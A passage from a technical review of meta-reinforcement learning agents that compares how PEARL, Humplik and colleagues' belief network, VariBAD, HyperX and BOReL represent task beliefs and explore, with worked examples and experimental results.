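The first is the policy's input, which contains $z$ but not the mean and variance behind it. The belief in the example has mean 1.67 and variance 0.33. A second belief could have the same mean and a variance of 0.001. If both happen to give the draw 1.67, the policy receives the same input and behaves the same way, although the first agent has good reason to test its guess and the second has almost none. The width of the belief affects only how much the guesses vary between draws. A policy that received the whole belief could respond to its width, for instance by running a quick test whenever the variance is large. In early experiments, Humplik and colleagues fed their policy samples from a learned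 posterior. This did worse than giving it a representation of the full belief, though they report no numbers.

The second is the critic's target, the quantity that the critic learns to match. The two targets differ in one symbol:

$$\text{Bayes-adaptive: } r+\gamma V(s',b'),\qquad \text{PEARL: } r+\gamma \bar V(s',\bar z).$$

The belief $b'$ already includes what the latest transition revealed, but PEARL's target uses the same $z$ before and after the step. The critic therefore values the next state as if the guess could never change. If an action reveals the task but yields no reward, the critic assigns no value to what it revealed. Later episodes don't fix this, because the agent can use that information only after drawing a new $z$, and the target contains no new draw.

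In the oracle bandit, suppose that the critic receives the exact starting belief instead of a draw, but that its target holds this belief fixed, as PEARL's holds $z$. An ordinary arm gives an average reward of 1.4, the oracle gives 0.55, and whatever comes afterwards has the same value in both cases. The critic therefore values an ordinary arm 0.85 higher than the oracle. With the updated belief in the target, the oracle is worth about three points more over ten pulls, which ranks it above an ordinary arm. Passing the mean and variance to the policy would therefore not be enough to make it choose the oracle. With a draw that stands for "arm 6 is the target", the gap in favor of pulling an arm is even larger, since the expected reward is 5 for arm 6 and 0.6 for the oracle.

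Rakelly and colleagues chose this design because they argue that off-policy methods that minimise the critic's error cannot directly control which states the policy visits, and so cannot learn a good random exploration strategy. PEARL instead explores through the randomness of its sampled guess. But their argument applies only to a critic without access to the belief. Once the belief is part of the state, the BAMDP is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy, and an off-policy critic can in principle learn its values.

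### Only roughly posterior sampling

Exact posterior sampling draws from the true belief and then follows the best policy for the task it has drawn. PEARL guarantees neither.

Rakelly and colleagues derive their objective as an evidence lower bound by assuming that the training signal is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of some data. A decoder's prediction loss can serve as one. The critic's error compares one of the critic's estimates with a target that depends on another, so it isn't the probability of anything the agent has observed, and minimising it does not pull $q$ towards the true posterior. Instead, the variance of $q$ depends on the balance between the critic's error, which pushes it down because noise in $z$ makes the critic's predictions worse, and the KL penalty, which pulls it towards 1. A different $\beta$ would therefore give the agent a different degree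 of uncertainty from the same evidence. The result is still roughly sensible, because when the context contains little information about the task, a wide $q$ does little harm to the critic's predictions.

The product of Gaussians also distorts the belief. Every factor narrows it, even one that adds no information. In a task without randomness, repeating an action in the same state gives no new information, but two identical factors with a variance of 1 multiply to a variance of 0.5. A Gaussian also has only one peak. If a robot searches for a goal along an arc and finds the middle empty, it should consider both ends more likely than the middle, but no Gaussian can represent that belief if $z$ measures the position along the arc.

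The policy for a drawn task is also not quite optimal for that task. If tasks A and B are equally likely and the context doesn't help distinguish them, half of the draws that represent A will be paired with training data from B, because the data always come from the true task. The critic then learns an average of both tasks for that value of $z$. This problem shrinks as contexts become more informative, so PEARL is closest to textbook posterior sampling when its training contexts nearly identify the task.

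### What the experiments measured

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on simulated robots in six families of tasks with episodes of 200 steps.

| Robot | What differs between tasks | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | forward or backward | 2 | the same 2 |
| Half-cheetah | target speed | 100 | 30 |
| Ant | forward or backward | 2 | the same 2 |
| Ant | goal location | 100 | 30 |
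| Humanoid | target direction | 100 | 30 |
| Walker | physical parameters of the body | 40 | 10 |

The PEARL paper compared its method with RL², reimplemented with the newer on-policy algorithm PPO, and with MAML and ProMP, which adapt to each new task by gradient steps. Averaged over three random seeds, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training samples than these on-policy methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% better in five of the six families. RL² did much better than in earlier reports, possibly because of PPO and better settings.

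PEARL needs much less training data than the baselines, but the comparison does not show that task inference is the reason, because the underlying reinforcement learning algorithms also differ. Hoppmann and Scholz think that PEARL's lead over MAML and RL² is most likely due to off-policy learning. Zintgraf and colleagues found that PEARL slightly outperformed even an oracle agent that knew the true task, which they attributed to training PEARL with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and the oracle with PPO, an on-policy one. Rakelly and colleagues got no reasonable results when they trained a recurrent agent off-policy, but Humplik and colleagues succeeded in the same year, so recurrent agents can be trained this way.

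The scores also leave out the start of each task, because Rakelly and colleagues report the return only after two episodes have gone into the context. PEARL has no data from the task in the first episode and acts on a guess drawn from the prior, but the return from that episode doesn't count. The Bayes-adaptive objective counts every episode, and when Zintgraf and colleagues plotted the early episodes, PEARL did well only from the third onward. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the same delay on Meta-World, a harder benchmark of robot manipulation.

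A separate experiment tested exploration with a point robot that had to find a goal on the edge of a semicircle and received a reward only within a certain distance of it, either 0.2 or 0.8. Rakelly and colleagues sampled 100 goals for training and another 100 for testing. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average and outperformed MAESN, an earlier agent that also uses a random latent task variable but adapts it by gradient steps. PEARL used about one million steps of meta-training, compared with about 100 million for MAESN.

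Finding the goal by trying one place per episode takes roughly five episodes. If the semicircle has a radius of 1, its edge is about 3.14 long, and with the smaller reward distance each visit rules out a stretch of about 0.4. Eight visits cover the whole edge, and checking eight equally likely stretches in random order takes 4.5 visits on average. Humplik and colleagues observed the same behaviour when they ran PEARL on a similar task. It tried one target per episode, while their own agent, whose policy receives a representation of the whole belief, swept along the semicircle.

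PEARL also had the help of a dense reward during meta-training, which measured how well the robot was doing at every step. Rakelly and colleagues used it because meta-training on sparse rewards means solving many hard exploration problems from scratch. The experiment therefore tests whether posterior sampling finds sparse goals once the agent knows how to reach any of them. It doesn't show whether PEARL could have learned this from sparse rewards alone.

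### Taking the design apart

Rakelly and colleagues then changed one component at a time.

They first replaced the encoder with a recurrent network that reads whole trajectories in order, and tested it on the half-cheetah with varying target speeds. The agent performed about as well as PEARL but took longer to train. Performance fell steeply when they also trained the actor and critic on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single transitions. At least on this family of tasks, then, the order-free encoder mainly speeds up training, while shuffled data for the actor and critic are essential.

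Next they drew the context batch from the entire buffer instead of from recent data, which hurt performance significantly. Using the same batch from the entire buffer as context and to train the actor and critic recovered some of the lost performance. They suggest that this overlap makes learning easier, perhaps because the encoder summarises the same transitions whose values the critic has to predict.

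The last change removed the randomness from $z$, so the encoder gave a single estimate instead of a distribution. This agent failed on the sparse navigation problem. Its only remaining randomness came from individual actions, so it was in the same position as the agent on the chain of states that draws a new guess at every step and keeps changing direction. The result is good evidence that holding a random guess for a whole episode works better than randomly varying individual actions around a fixed guess. It does not show that a sampled guess is better than the full belief, because the failed variant's policy also had no measure of uncertainty and its critic assigned no value to information.

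### What later work kept and changed

Several later methods kept PEARL's encoder and changed other parts. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues changed only the policy, adding units that scale the activity of other units up or down depending on the input. In their experiments with PEARL and with a gradient-based method, the change made little difference on simple problems and helped more on harder ones. They suggest that one ordinary network struggles to hold very different behaviours and to switch between them based on a short input vector.

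Other extensions of PEARL change the latent variable. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIGR, which uses a recurrent encoder and a richer distribution than a single Gaussian, and SiMPL, which samples latent skills for long tasks with sparse rewards. The paper also argues that PEARL-style agents handle tasks that differ in a numerical value, such as a target speed, but struggle when tasks differ in kind or change over time.

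Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that the fixed Gaussian prior squeezes distinct kinds of task into one smooth space. They also object to training the encoder and the policy together, because the encoder needs informative data and only a competent policy can collect them. Their encoder learns on a simplified robot by predicting the next state, the reward and the task's label, with a prior that can add new clusters of tasks as needed. Unlike in PEARL, no gradient from the policy or critic reaches the encoder. The policy still receives a single $z$. In tests on several simulated robots, the final tracking error was at least 94.75% lower than that of the baselines, which included PEARL. The system also had separately trained motor controllers, so only part of that improvement can be credited to the encoder.

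A third group of methods tried to improve exploration. The survey *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck et al., 2023) attributes PEARL's inefficient exploration to its use of a single policy that both explores and exploits, and always acts as if it knew the task. DREAM, one of the alternatives in the survey, trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting. During meta-training, the exploiting policy receives a compressed description of the true task, and the exploring policy earns a reward when its data bring the encoder's estimate closer to that description. This reward would favour choosing the oracle in the oracle bandit. However, DREAM needs privileged information and enough episodes to explore before returns start to count.

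PEARL's basic layout has lasted longest in offline meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on recorded data. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that nearly all later offline methods of this type use it. FOCAL, an influential one, made the encoder deterministic and trained it to separate the tasks rather than to reduce the critic's error. Jeong and colleagues' critic still uses the same $z$ before and after the step.

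That does little harm in their setting, because the agent receives a ready-made batch of transitions from the new task and does not have to explore. They address a different weakness of the layout, which is that a task beyond the training range gives a $z$ that the policy was not trained on, however good the encoder is. They therefore push the latent values of training tasks outwards and train the policy on the results in a learned model, relying on the model less where its predictions are uncertain. On eight families of simulated robot tasks, this gave a higher average return on tasks beyond the training range than any of five baselines. Dorfman and colleagues, by contrast, used PEARL as a baseline for BOReL, an agent that learns from recorded data and then has to explore the new task by itself.

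## Humplik's belief network and VariBAD: policies that see the whole belief

PEARL's policy acts on one draw from its belief, and its critic values the next state as if that draw could never change. Two agents from 2019 remove both restrictions. Their policies receive the whole belief, updated after every step, and are trained on the return over the whole meta-episode, so both count as Bayes-adaptive agents. Humplik and colleagues train a separate belief network on the true description of each task. VariBAD, the agent of Zintgraf and colleagues, learns what distinguishes the tasks without such descriptions, by predicting rewards and transitions.

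### A network trained on the true task

People who design a set of training tasks usually know what sets the tasks apart, such as where the goal is or how often each arm gives a reward. Humplik and colleagues use this privileged information as a training label. Their agent has a belief network, an actor and a critic. The belief network uses an LSTM to read the history of states, actions and rewards, and outputs a probability distribution over task descriptions $w$. As in PEARL, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates their value. Both receive features from the belief network along with their usual inputs.

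These features are the activations of the belief network's second-to-last layer. The final output can be very small, for instance a mean and a variance for a goal's position, and the layer before it holds more information. After meta-training, the agent no longer needs labels because the belief network computes its features from the history alone.

In theory, an actor that receives the exact belief needs no memory of its own. Humplik and colleagues still gave the actor and the critic an LSTM in most experiments, partly because some of their tasks have hidden information besides the task description. They also tried versions without the LSTM on their simplest problems, but these worked only where the belief became useful early in training.

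### Why the loss leads to the true belief

Each training example pairs a history $h_t$ with the one true task $w$, and the loss is $-\log q(w\mid h_t)$, where $q$ is the network's output. Although every label is definite, the network learns graded probabilities, because the same history can occur in many tasks. As in RL²'s training, random sampling produces these tasks in the right proportions: among all training histories equal to $h_t$, task $w$ is the label in a fraction $b_t(w)$ of them. The average loss for this history is therefore

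$$-\sum_w b_t(w)\log q(w\mid h_t)\;=\;-\sum_w b_t(w)\log b_t(w)\;+\;KL\big(b_t\,\|\,q\big).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true belief, which the network cannot change. The second is zero if $q$ equals $b_t$ and positive otherwise, so only the true belief minimizes the loss.

In the oracle bandit, a miss on arm 4 leaves nine possible targets, each with probability 1/9. A network that outputs these probabilities has an average loss of $\ln 9$, about 2.20. One that ignores the miss and leaves 1/10 on every arm has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30. A network that puts 0.9 on arm 6 and spreads the rest over the other eight arms has a loss of about 3.91, because in eight cases out of nine it gave the true target a probability of only 0.0125.

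This KL divergence takes the true belief as its first argument, whereas training with an ELBO puts the approximation first. The order matters when the network cannot match the belief exactly. The log loss becomes very large if the network rules out a task that may still be the true one, so a network of limited flexibility ends up too uncertain. Humplik and colleagues expect this from their own agent, which treats the components of a task description as independent. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the bottom left or top right corner of a square. Left and right are then equally likely, as are top and bottom, so the network would give each of the four corners a probability of one quarter, although the goal cannot be at two of them.

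Since the true belief does not depend on how the agent explores, the belief network can also learn from old data, and Humplik and colleagues train the whole agent off-policy. The network still generalises imperfectly from old data to new, and on a search task its prediction loss was higher on fresh trajectories than on stored ones. They narrowed this gap with an information bottleneck, a layer that adds noise to the features and penalises information the predictions don't need. Stronger regularisation also made the agent learn faster.

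### What the labels gained

Humplik and colleagues trained on 100 tasks in most experiments, tested on 1,000 new ones, and counted all reward from the first step. The hidden description and the reward differed by environment:

| Environment | Hidden description | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 20 arms, 100 pulls | success probability of each arm | 0 or 1 |
| Target on a semicircle | angle of the target | 1 on arrival, then back to the start |
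| Half-cheetah | target speed between 3 and 10 | highest at the target speed |
| Noisy target | position of the target in a square | 0 or 1 at random, more often 1 near the target |
| Numpad | order of up to four tiles | 1 for each new correct step in the order |

A point, a rolling ball and a four-legged robot each searched the semicircle. The main baseline had the same actor and critic with LSTM memories but no belief network, which makes it essentially RL² with a newer training algorithm. Both agents could use the same off-policy method, so the comparison is cleaner than PEARL's, which was against an on-policy RL².

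The agent with task descriptions outperformed every agent without labels on the cheetah, the noisy target, and the semicircle with the ball and with the four-legged robot. It also outperformed the baseline on the bandit. The exception was the point on the semicircle when the agents trained with PPO, which discards old data. Humplik and colleagues think the belief network then had too little to learn from. They repeated the bandit experiments 15 times and the point semicircle 8 times, but the larger experiments only 3 times, so the evidence on the harder problems is limited.

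A further comparison tests whether a separate module helps beyond the labels themselves. In the auxiliary-head agent, the actor and critic predict the task as an extra output, so the labels shape their memory directly. This agent had the same information during training as the agent with the separate belief network but did worse.

Numpad was the hardest environment. A rolling ball has to touch tiles on a 3 by 3 grid in an unknown order. Correct tiles light up, and a wrong one resets the lights, so the agent must remember both the longest correct sequence and its failed attempts to extend it, sometimes for more than 100 steps. In each training episode, the agent could see a random part of the order, which helped it learn to move between tiles, but it saw none of the order during evaluation. Agents trained on 90% of the 704 possible orders did not generalise fully to the rest.

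The Numpad belief can be plotted directly because the network outputs a probability for each tile at each place in the order. In Humplik and colleagues' example, the agent has found the first two tiles, and the belief about the third concentrates on their neighbours. This is correct because consecutive tiles in every order are adjacent, a rule the network learned from the training tasks.

### What the label should contain

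The method needs someone to label the task, which is trivial for a goal position but may not be for a real kitchen. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes such labels as often unavailable or too rigid in practice.

The choice of task label affects what the agent learns. On Numpad, Humplik and colleagues compared the full task description with three weaker labels: the action of an expert trained on that task, the task's index number, and a vector learned in advance to represent the task. All three helped, but the full description worked best. An index number doesn't indicate which tasks are similar, and a new task has no number. The expert's action and the learned vector led to more overfitting on the training tasks.

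A label can contain too little information for good exploration. In the bandit, a network trained to predict the best arm did worse than one trained to predict all the arms' probabilities, though still better than the baseline. For example, an agent might face two arms with reward probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, or two with 0.9 and 0.1, without knowing which arm is which. Its belief about the best arm is fifty-fifty in both cases, but finding the better arm increases expected reward far more in the second. An actor that received only this belief could not tell the cases apart.

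A label can also include details that are irrelevant to the task. If a kitchen's label included the colour of its walls, a belief network would have to infer that colour, and the log loss would give it as much weight as a detail that affects the cooking. PEARL's encoder would not have to infer it. Humplik and colleagues note that an agent often does not need the full belief to act optimally.

### VariBAD: a belief learned by prediction

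VariBAD replaces the label with a latent task variable $m$, in most experiments a vector of five numbers. It assumes that all tasks share the same reward and transition functions apart from this vector, so that $R_M(s,a)\approx R(s,a;m)$ and likewise for transitions. An agent that knows $m$ then knows everything it needs about the task. In a new task, with its weights frozen, the agent repeats four steps:

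1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the latest action, reward and state and updates its hidden state.
2. From the hidden state, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for each component of $m$. This Gaussian is the belief. Before any experience, its target is mean 0 and variance 1 in every component.
3. The policy, an ordinary network without memory, receives the environment state together with the means and variances, and chooses an action.
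4. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the agent goes back to step 1.

Unlike PEARL's policy, VariBAD's receives all ten numbers that describe the belief, and they change at every step.

The third network, the decoder, is used only during meta-training. The encoder reads a recorded meta-episode up to some step $t$ and produces a belief. Given a value of $m$ sampled from that belief, along with the states and actions, the decoder learns to predict the rewards and next states of the entire meta-episode, including the steps after $t$. The actions are inputs because they come from the policy and are not a property of the task.

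Predicting the future makes the encoder useful for exploration. At step $t$ the encoder receives only past data, so it can help with later predictions only by storing what that data implies about places the agent has not visited.

### The objective, and one KL term by hand

The encoder and decoder maximise an ELBO for every step $t$ of the meta-episode. With $\tau_{:t}$ for the experience up to step $t$ and $\tau_{:H^+}$ for the whole meta-episode, it is

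$$\text{ELBO}_t=\mathbb E_{m\sim q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-KL\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term measures the decoder's predictions and splits into a sum over steps, with one part for each next state and one for each reward. The second penalises the distance between the new belief and the belief one step earlier. At the very start, the earlier belief is the standard Gaussian. The complete agent maximises

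$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{M}\Big[J+\lambda\sum_{t}\text{ELBO}_t\Big],$$

where $J$ is the return over the meta-episode and $\lambda$ weighs the two goals against each other.

For one component of $m$, the KL divergence of a new Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from an old one with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ is

$$KL=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

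Suppose the first observation moves the belief from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The penalty is $\ln 2+(0.25+1)/2-0.5=0.693+0.625-0.5=0.82$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The move is worthwhile if it improves the log-probability of the predictions by more than this penalty. If the next observation adds nothing, the belief can stay the same, and the penalty for that step is zero.

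With a fixed standard Gaussian as the prior, the same belief would add a KL penalty of 0.82 nats at every later step, even if it did not change. An almost certain belief, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, would add 4.6 nats each time. A fixed prior thus pushes the belief back towards uncertainty long after the agent has identified the task. Zintgraf and colleagues observed this in their 2021 journal version, using a small grid with a hidden goal. After the agent had found the goal, the variance rose sharply under a fixed prior but collapsed in the standard version. The fixed prior also reduced performance significantly in a navigation task with sparse rewards. With no KL term, the encoder mapped each history to its own point with zero variance, and performance fell slightly.

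Using the previous belief as the prior only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, which adds just the newest observation because the previous belief already contains the past. VariBAD's decoder predicts the whole past again at each step, which counts old evidence more than once. The experiments also scale the KL term by 0.01 in the grid and 0.1 on the half-cheetah, so the 0.82 nats would count as about 0.008 in the grid. The objective is well motivated but does not guarantee that the encoder outputs the true posterior.

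Zintgraf and colleagues point out that VariBAD reduces to RL² without the decoder and its loss. The recurrent encoder still processes the history and passes its output to the policy, but both are trained only on the return.

### Why the reward gradient stays out of the encoder

Zintgraf and colleagues usually train the encoder with the ELBO alone, although the combined objective suggests training everything together. The policy takes the means and variances as inputs, just like the environment state, and the gradient of the return does not flow back through them into the encoder.

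The main benefit of blocking the gradient is speed. PPO, the algorithm that trains the policy, goes over each batch of data several times. If the encoder changed on every pass, it would have to reprocess all the histories each time, and training took about 66% longer when Zintgraf and colleagues let it change. Blocking the gradient also removes the need to tune $\lambda$, because the two losses no longer update the same weights. In their tests, letting the gradient through helped slightly when an ant-like robot had to run forward or backward, but clearly hurt performance when the ant had to find a goal and the two losses were badly balanced.

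Humplik and colleagues also block the gradient, so the belief network learns only to represent the belief well. They therefore don't have to balance two losses whose gradients might interfere. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* adds that policy gradients are noisy, and that a belief trained on them would reflect what is useful to the current policy instead of the structure of the task.

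The drawback is that the encoder learns whatever helps prediction, whether or not it matters for the return. PEARL's encoder has the opposite bias, since it learns only from the critic's error. Designers can limit the problem by choosing what the decoder predicts. On all the simulated robots, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards. They did this even for a walking robot whose body changes from task to task, because it worked better than also predicting the robot's movements.

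### The gridworld, episode by episode

The first test of VariBAD uses the 5 by 5 grid from the earlier comparison of hand-coded strategies. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is hidden in any cell that is not close to the start. Every step on the goal gives 1 and every other step gives -0.1, so each step saved in the search adds 1.1 to the return. After 15 steps the agent returns to the start while the goal stays where it is. Training maximises the return over four episodes, or 60 steps. The conference version also gives 45 steps in one place, but the journal version has 60 throughout.

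From the third episode, VariBAD performs as well as an agent that knows the goal, averaged over 20 training runs. The Bayes-optimal strategy reaches this level one episode earlier, and posterior sampling reaches it three episodes later. Zintgraf and colleagues switched off random action choice for the demonstration, so all of VariBAD's exploration comes from the policy's response to the belief.

VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution in 4 of 20 runs, and RL² in none. The other runs of both agents came very close, but the cells they left for the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path from the start, so searching them required a detour. An agent can therefore look Bayes-optimal in a plot of average returns even though most of its training runs found a slightly worse strategy.

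The two agents differed more when they continued past the horizon they had trained for. In the fifth and sixth episodes, RL²'s performance dropped, while VariBAD's stayed the same. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute the drop to instability in RL²'s 128-dimensional hidden state. VariBAD's belief had already concentrated on the right goal, and further data did not change it. This may be because the decoder's training pushes the encoder to represent a quantity that stays constant throughout the task.

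### What the decoder shows of the belief

In the grid, the reward decoder outputs the probability of a reward in each of the 25 cells, so feeding it the encoder's current belief produces a map of where the goal might be. Before the first step, the map covers every cell that can contain a goal. As the agent moves, the probabilities of visited cells drop to zero, while unvisited cells stay possible. When the agent reaches the goal, the map narrows to that cell, the variances of $m$ fall close to zero and the means settle at fixed values.

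The map is close to the exact belief. With $n$ candidate cells left, each should have probability $1/n$, but the decoder's values are generally a little too high.

The map also depends on what the decoder has to predict during training. Zintgraf and colleagues trained four versions, which all show the correct goal once the agent has found it but differ before that:

| Decoder predicts | Map before the goal is found | Performance |
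|---|---|---|
| Past and future steps | visited cells empty, unvisited cells possible | good |
| Past steps only | nearly all cells empty | worse |
| Future steps only | unvisited cells possible, some visited cells too | good |
| Next step only | low probabilities | worse |

The losses explain the maps. A decoder trained to predict only the past never has to predict the reward in an unvisited cell, so it can mark all of these cells as empty without penalty. A decoder trained to predict only the future rarely has to predict rewards in visited cells, because the agent seldom returns to them, so its predictions there are noise.

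The version trained only on the future performs well although its map is wrong for some visited cells. The policy never uses the map and instead takes the means and variances of $m$ as input. The decoder is a separate network that extracts one kind of information from them. A wrong map may therefore reflect the decoder's training, while the belief vector still contains the information the policy needs.

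### Robots that adapt within one episode

Zintgraf and colleagues then tested VariBAD on six families of simulated robot tasks. Three robots had to run forward or backward, a half-cheetah had to match a target speed, an ant had to reach a goal, and a walker's body parameters varied. Each method trained with 10 random seeds per family. VariBAD and RL² trained for return over two episodes of 200 steps, and the test ran for five episodes.

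Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD did better than RL² on five of the task families and equally well on the target-speed family. In several families it came close to an agent that knew the task from the start, even though it had to identify the task during its first episode. In forward or backward running, PEARL could spend its first two episodes moving the wrong way, because it acted on one sampled guess about the task for a whole episode. The gradient-based methods, E-MAML and ProMP, also did poorly at first. They are designed to collect several episodes of data before adapting, so the test favours agents that update at every step.

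These tasks require little exploration, however, because the rewards are dense and almost any movement reveals whether the robot is going the right way. The experiment therefore tests how quickly an agent can infer the task and change its behaviour, but not whether it would give up reward for information, as in the oracle bandit.

Despite its advantage, VariBAD needs more training data than PEARL because its policy learns on-policy, while PEARL's learns off-policy. On the forward-or-backward half-cheetah, Zintgraf and colleagues estimate about 24 hours of training for PEARL, 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL². Dorfman and colleagues later combined VariBAD with off-policy learning in BOReL.

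The Meta-World benchmark is harder. A robot arm has to reach a point, push an object to a target, or pick up an object and place it, without being told where the target is. The table shows success rates in per cent. The figures for the three older methods come from the benchmark's creators and are for the tenth episode in a task.

| Method | Episode | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
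| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

The 29% is an average over 20 training runs, of which VariBAD learned the task in 6 and learned nothing in the other 14. If the failed runs scored zero, the successful ones must have succeeded almost every time. So the agent could represent a good strategy, but most runs never found it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that it explored too little during meta-training, and longer episodes helped somewhat.

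### When meta-training never finds the reward

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) test that suspicion in a follow-up paper, *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two kinds of exploration. Task exploration is what a trained agent does to find out which task it is in. Meta-exploration is the search, during meta-training, for a good way of doing this. An agent can only learn that a way of exploring helps if it has tried it and then used what it learned.

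Their clearest example is a half-cheetah that has to run forward or backward but receives the usual reward only after it has moved more than 5 units from the start. Before that, it receives only a small penalty for its movements. The best strategy is to run just past 5 units in one direction, check the reward, and turn around if the direction was wrong. With only two tasks, the exact belief is easy to compute, so Zintgraf and colleagues also trained an agent that received it. The belief is fifty-fifty until the first reward beyond 5 units and certain afterwards.

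Every agent in the test, including PEARL and the gradient-based methods, failed without help. Meta-training then included a bonus for reaching new combinations of state and belief. One network with fixed random weights turns each combination into a vector, and a second network learns to reproduce these vectors for the combinations the agent has visited. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar combinations and large for new ones.

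| Agent | Return without bonus | Return with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 | 477 |
| Humplik's belief network | −0.1 | 840 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 | 462 |
| Exact belief | −3.0 | 824 |

In the last row, the agent learned nothing useful even with the exact belief, so what it lacked was the experience of running far enough and turning back. Adding a bonus for new states that ignored the belief raised this agent only to 639. States on the far side no longer counted as new once the agent had visited them in other tasks, so it ran out of the zone and, if the direction was wrong, went back and stayed there. When the bonus includes the belief, the same place becomes new again after the agent has learned which task it is in.

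VariBAD gains less from the bonus than the exact-belief agent because its belief is meaningless early in training. Zintgraf and colleagues add a second bonus equal to the decoder's prediction error, which draws the agent to places where the encoder still has something to learn. The two bonuses together make up HyperX, which reached 820. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so the finished agent maximises only the real return. RL² cannot use the prediction-error bonus because it has no decoder. In this experiment, an explicit belief module helped meta-training find a good strategy, regardless of whether it is useful to the trained agent.

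Another of their tasks resembles a spatial version of the oracle bandit. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle, and the agent can see it only from a mountain in the middle, where each climbing step is penalized. Climbing first gives the higher expected return. VariBAD, RL² and Humplik's agent all learned to walk around the circle until they hit the treasure, while HyperX learned to climb in all 10 runs. A single random action is enough to try the oracle in the bandit, but the agent here has to take a long series of penalized steps before it sees the treasure from the mountain, and random variation rarely produces such a series.

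VariBAD can learn from sparse rewards on some tasks. It solved a sparse navigation task and the sparse version of the Meta-World tasks without any bonus. On a sparse version of the task in which an ant searches for a goal, it found more goals than RL² and PEARL, which only learned to reach nearby ones, but fewer than HyperX.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

A Bayesian agent can never come to believe in a task to which its prior gives zero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. VariBAD learns its prior from the training tasks. When a task lies outside them, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder's inference to be wrong and the policy to receive beliefs that did not occur in training and that it cannot interpret. They suggest training further on the new tasks, or using the decoder's prediction errors as a warning sign.

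Later results fit this expectation. Hoppmann and Scholz compare agents on simulated robot tasks outside the training range, using results from the paper on TrMRL, an agent with a transformer memory. TrMRL's return stayed near −100, while VariBAD's varied between −100 and −300. On the half-cheetah with target speeds, RL² reached about −150. These are rough readings from plots, but they give no sign that an explicit belief helps an agent on unfamiliar tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz add that VariBAD's near-optimal exploration has been demonstrated only on small task distributions, not on more complex ones.

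### How much the Gaussian form restricts the belief

VariBAD's belief is a single Gaussian with independent components, so like PEARL's it has only one peak. If $m$ were the goal's position, this belief could not represent a goal that may be at either end of an arc but not in the middle. But $m$ does not have to be a position. The encoder and decoder learn what its values mean, so one region of the latent space can represent "the middle is empty and both ends are possible".

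The ELBO even favours this use of $m$. Suppose the goal is at A or B with equal probability. If each value of $m$ stood for one definite goal, a draw from the belief would be wrong half the time, and a decoder that confidently predicts the wrong goal has a very large loss. The loss is lower if every likely draw leads the decoder to give each goal equal probability. Much of the agent's uncertainty can therefore end up in the location of the Gaussian instead of its width.

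Readers may be misled if they take the variance of VariBAD's belief as a direct measure of how unsure the agent is. In the gridworld, the variances rose a little before the agent found the goal, although each empty cell reduced the true uncertainty. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the standard Gaussian is a poor prior and that the agent could learn a better one. The rise is also consistent with the variance measuring only part of the uncertainty. A policy can still learn to use such a belief.

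The evidence that the Gaussian form does little harm is indirect. VariBAD comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in the grid, where the exact belief is flat over many cells, unlike a Gaussian. Zintgraf and colleagues also varied the number of components. In these tasks, one or two were too few, and any larger number worked, with only a small loss at 1,000 components in the grid and 300 on the ant. Humplik's agent mostly avoids this issue because its policy takes the belief network's inner features as input rather than the distribution computed from them.

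## BOReL: learning to explore from recorded data

VariBAD's policy learns on-policy, so meta-training requires running the current policy repeatedly in the training tasks. With real robots or patients, this is expensive and sometimes unsafe. Dorfman and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to explore from recorded data alone, and developed BOReL (Bayesian offline reinforcement learning) to do so.

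The dataset contains the full training logs of standard reinforcement learning agents, one for each training task, each trained from scratch. The meta-agent trains on these logs without acting in any environment. It is then tested on a new task from the same distribution, where it can act and must work out which task it is in.

In the main example, a point robot must reach a goal somewhere on a semicircle of radius 1. It earns a reward of 1 for each step within 0.2 of the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each logged agent learned where its own goal was and eventually ran straight to it. An agent that does not know the goal should instead sweep along the semicircle, which no logged agent had any reason to do.

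### Attaching the belief to recorded states

BOReL trains in three steps:

1. VariBAD's encoder and decoder learn from the recorded trajectories. The trainer joins consecutive episodes of the same task into one long trajectory.
2. The encoder reads each trajectory from its beginning and outputs a belief after every step, as means and variances of the latent task variable. The trainer attaches this belief to the recorded state.
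3. An off-policy algorithm trains on the result, treating each pair of state and belief as an ordinary state.

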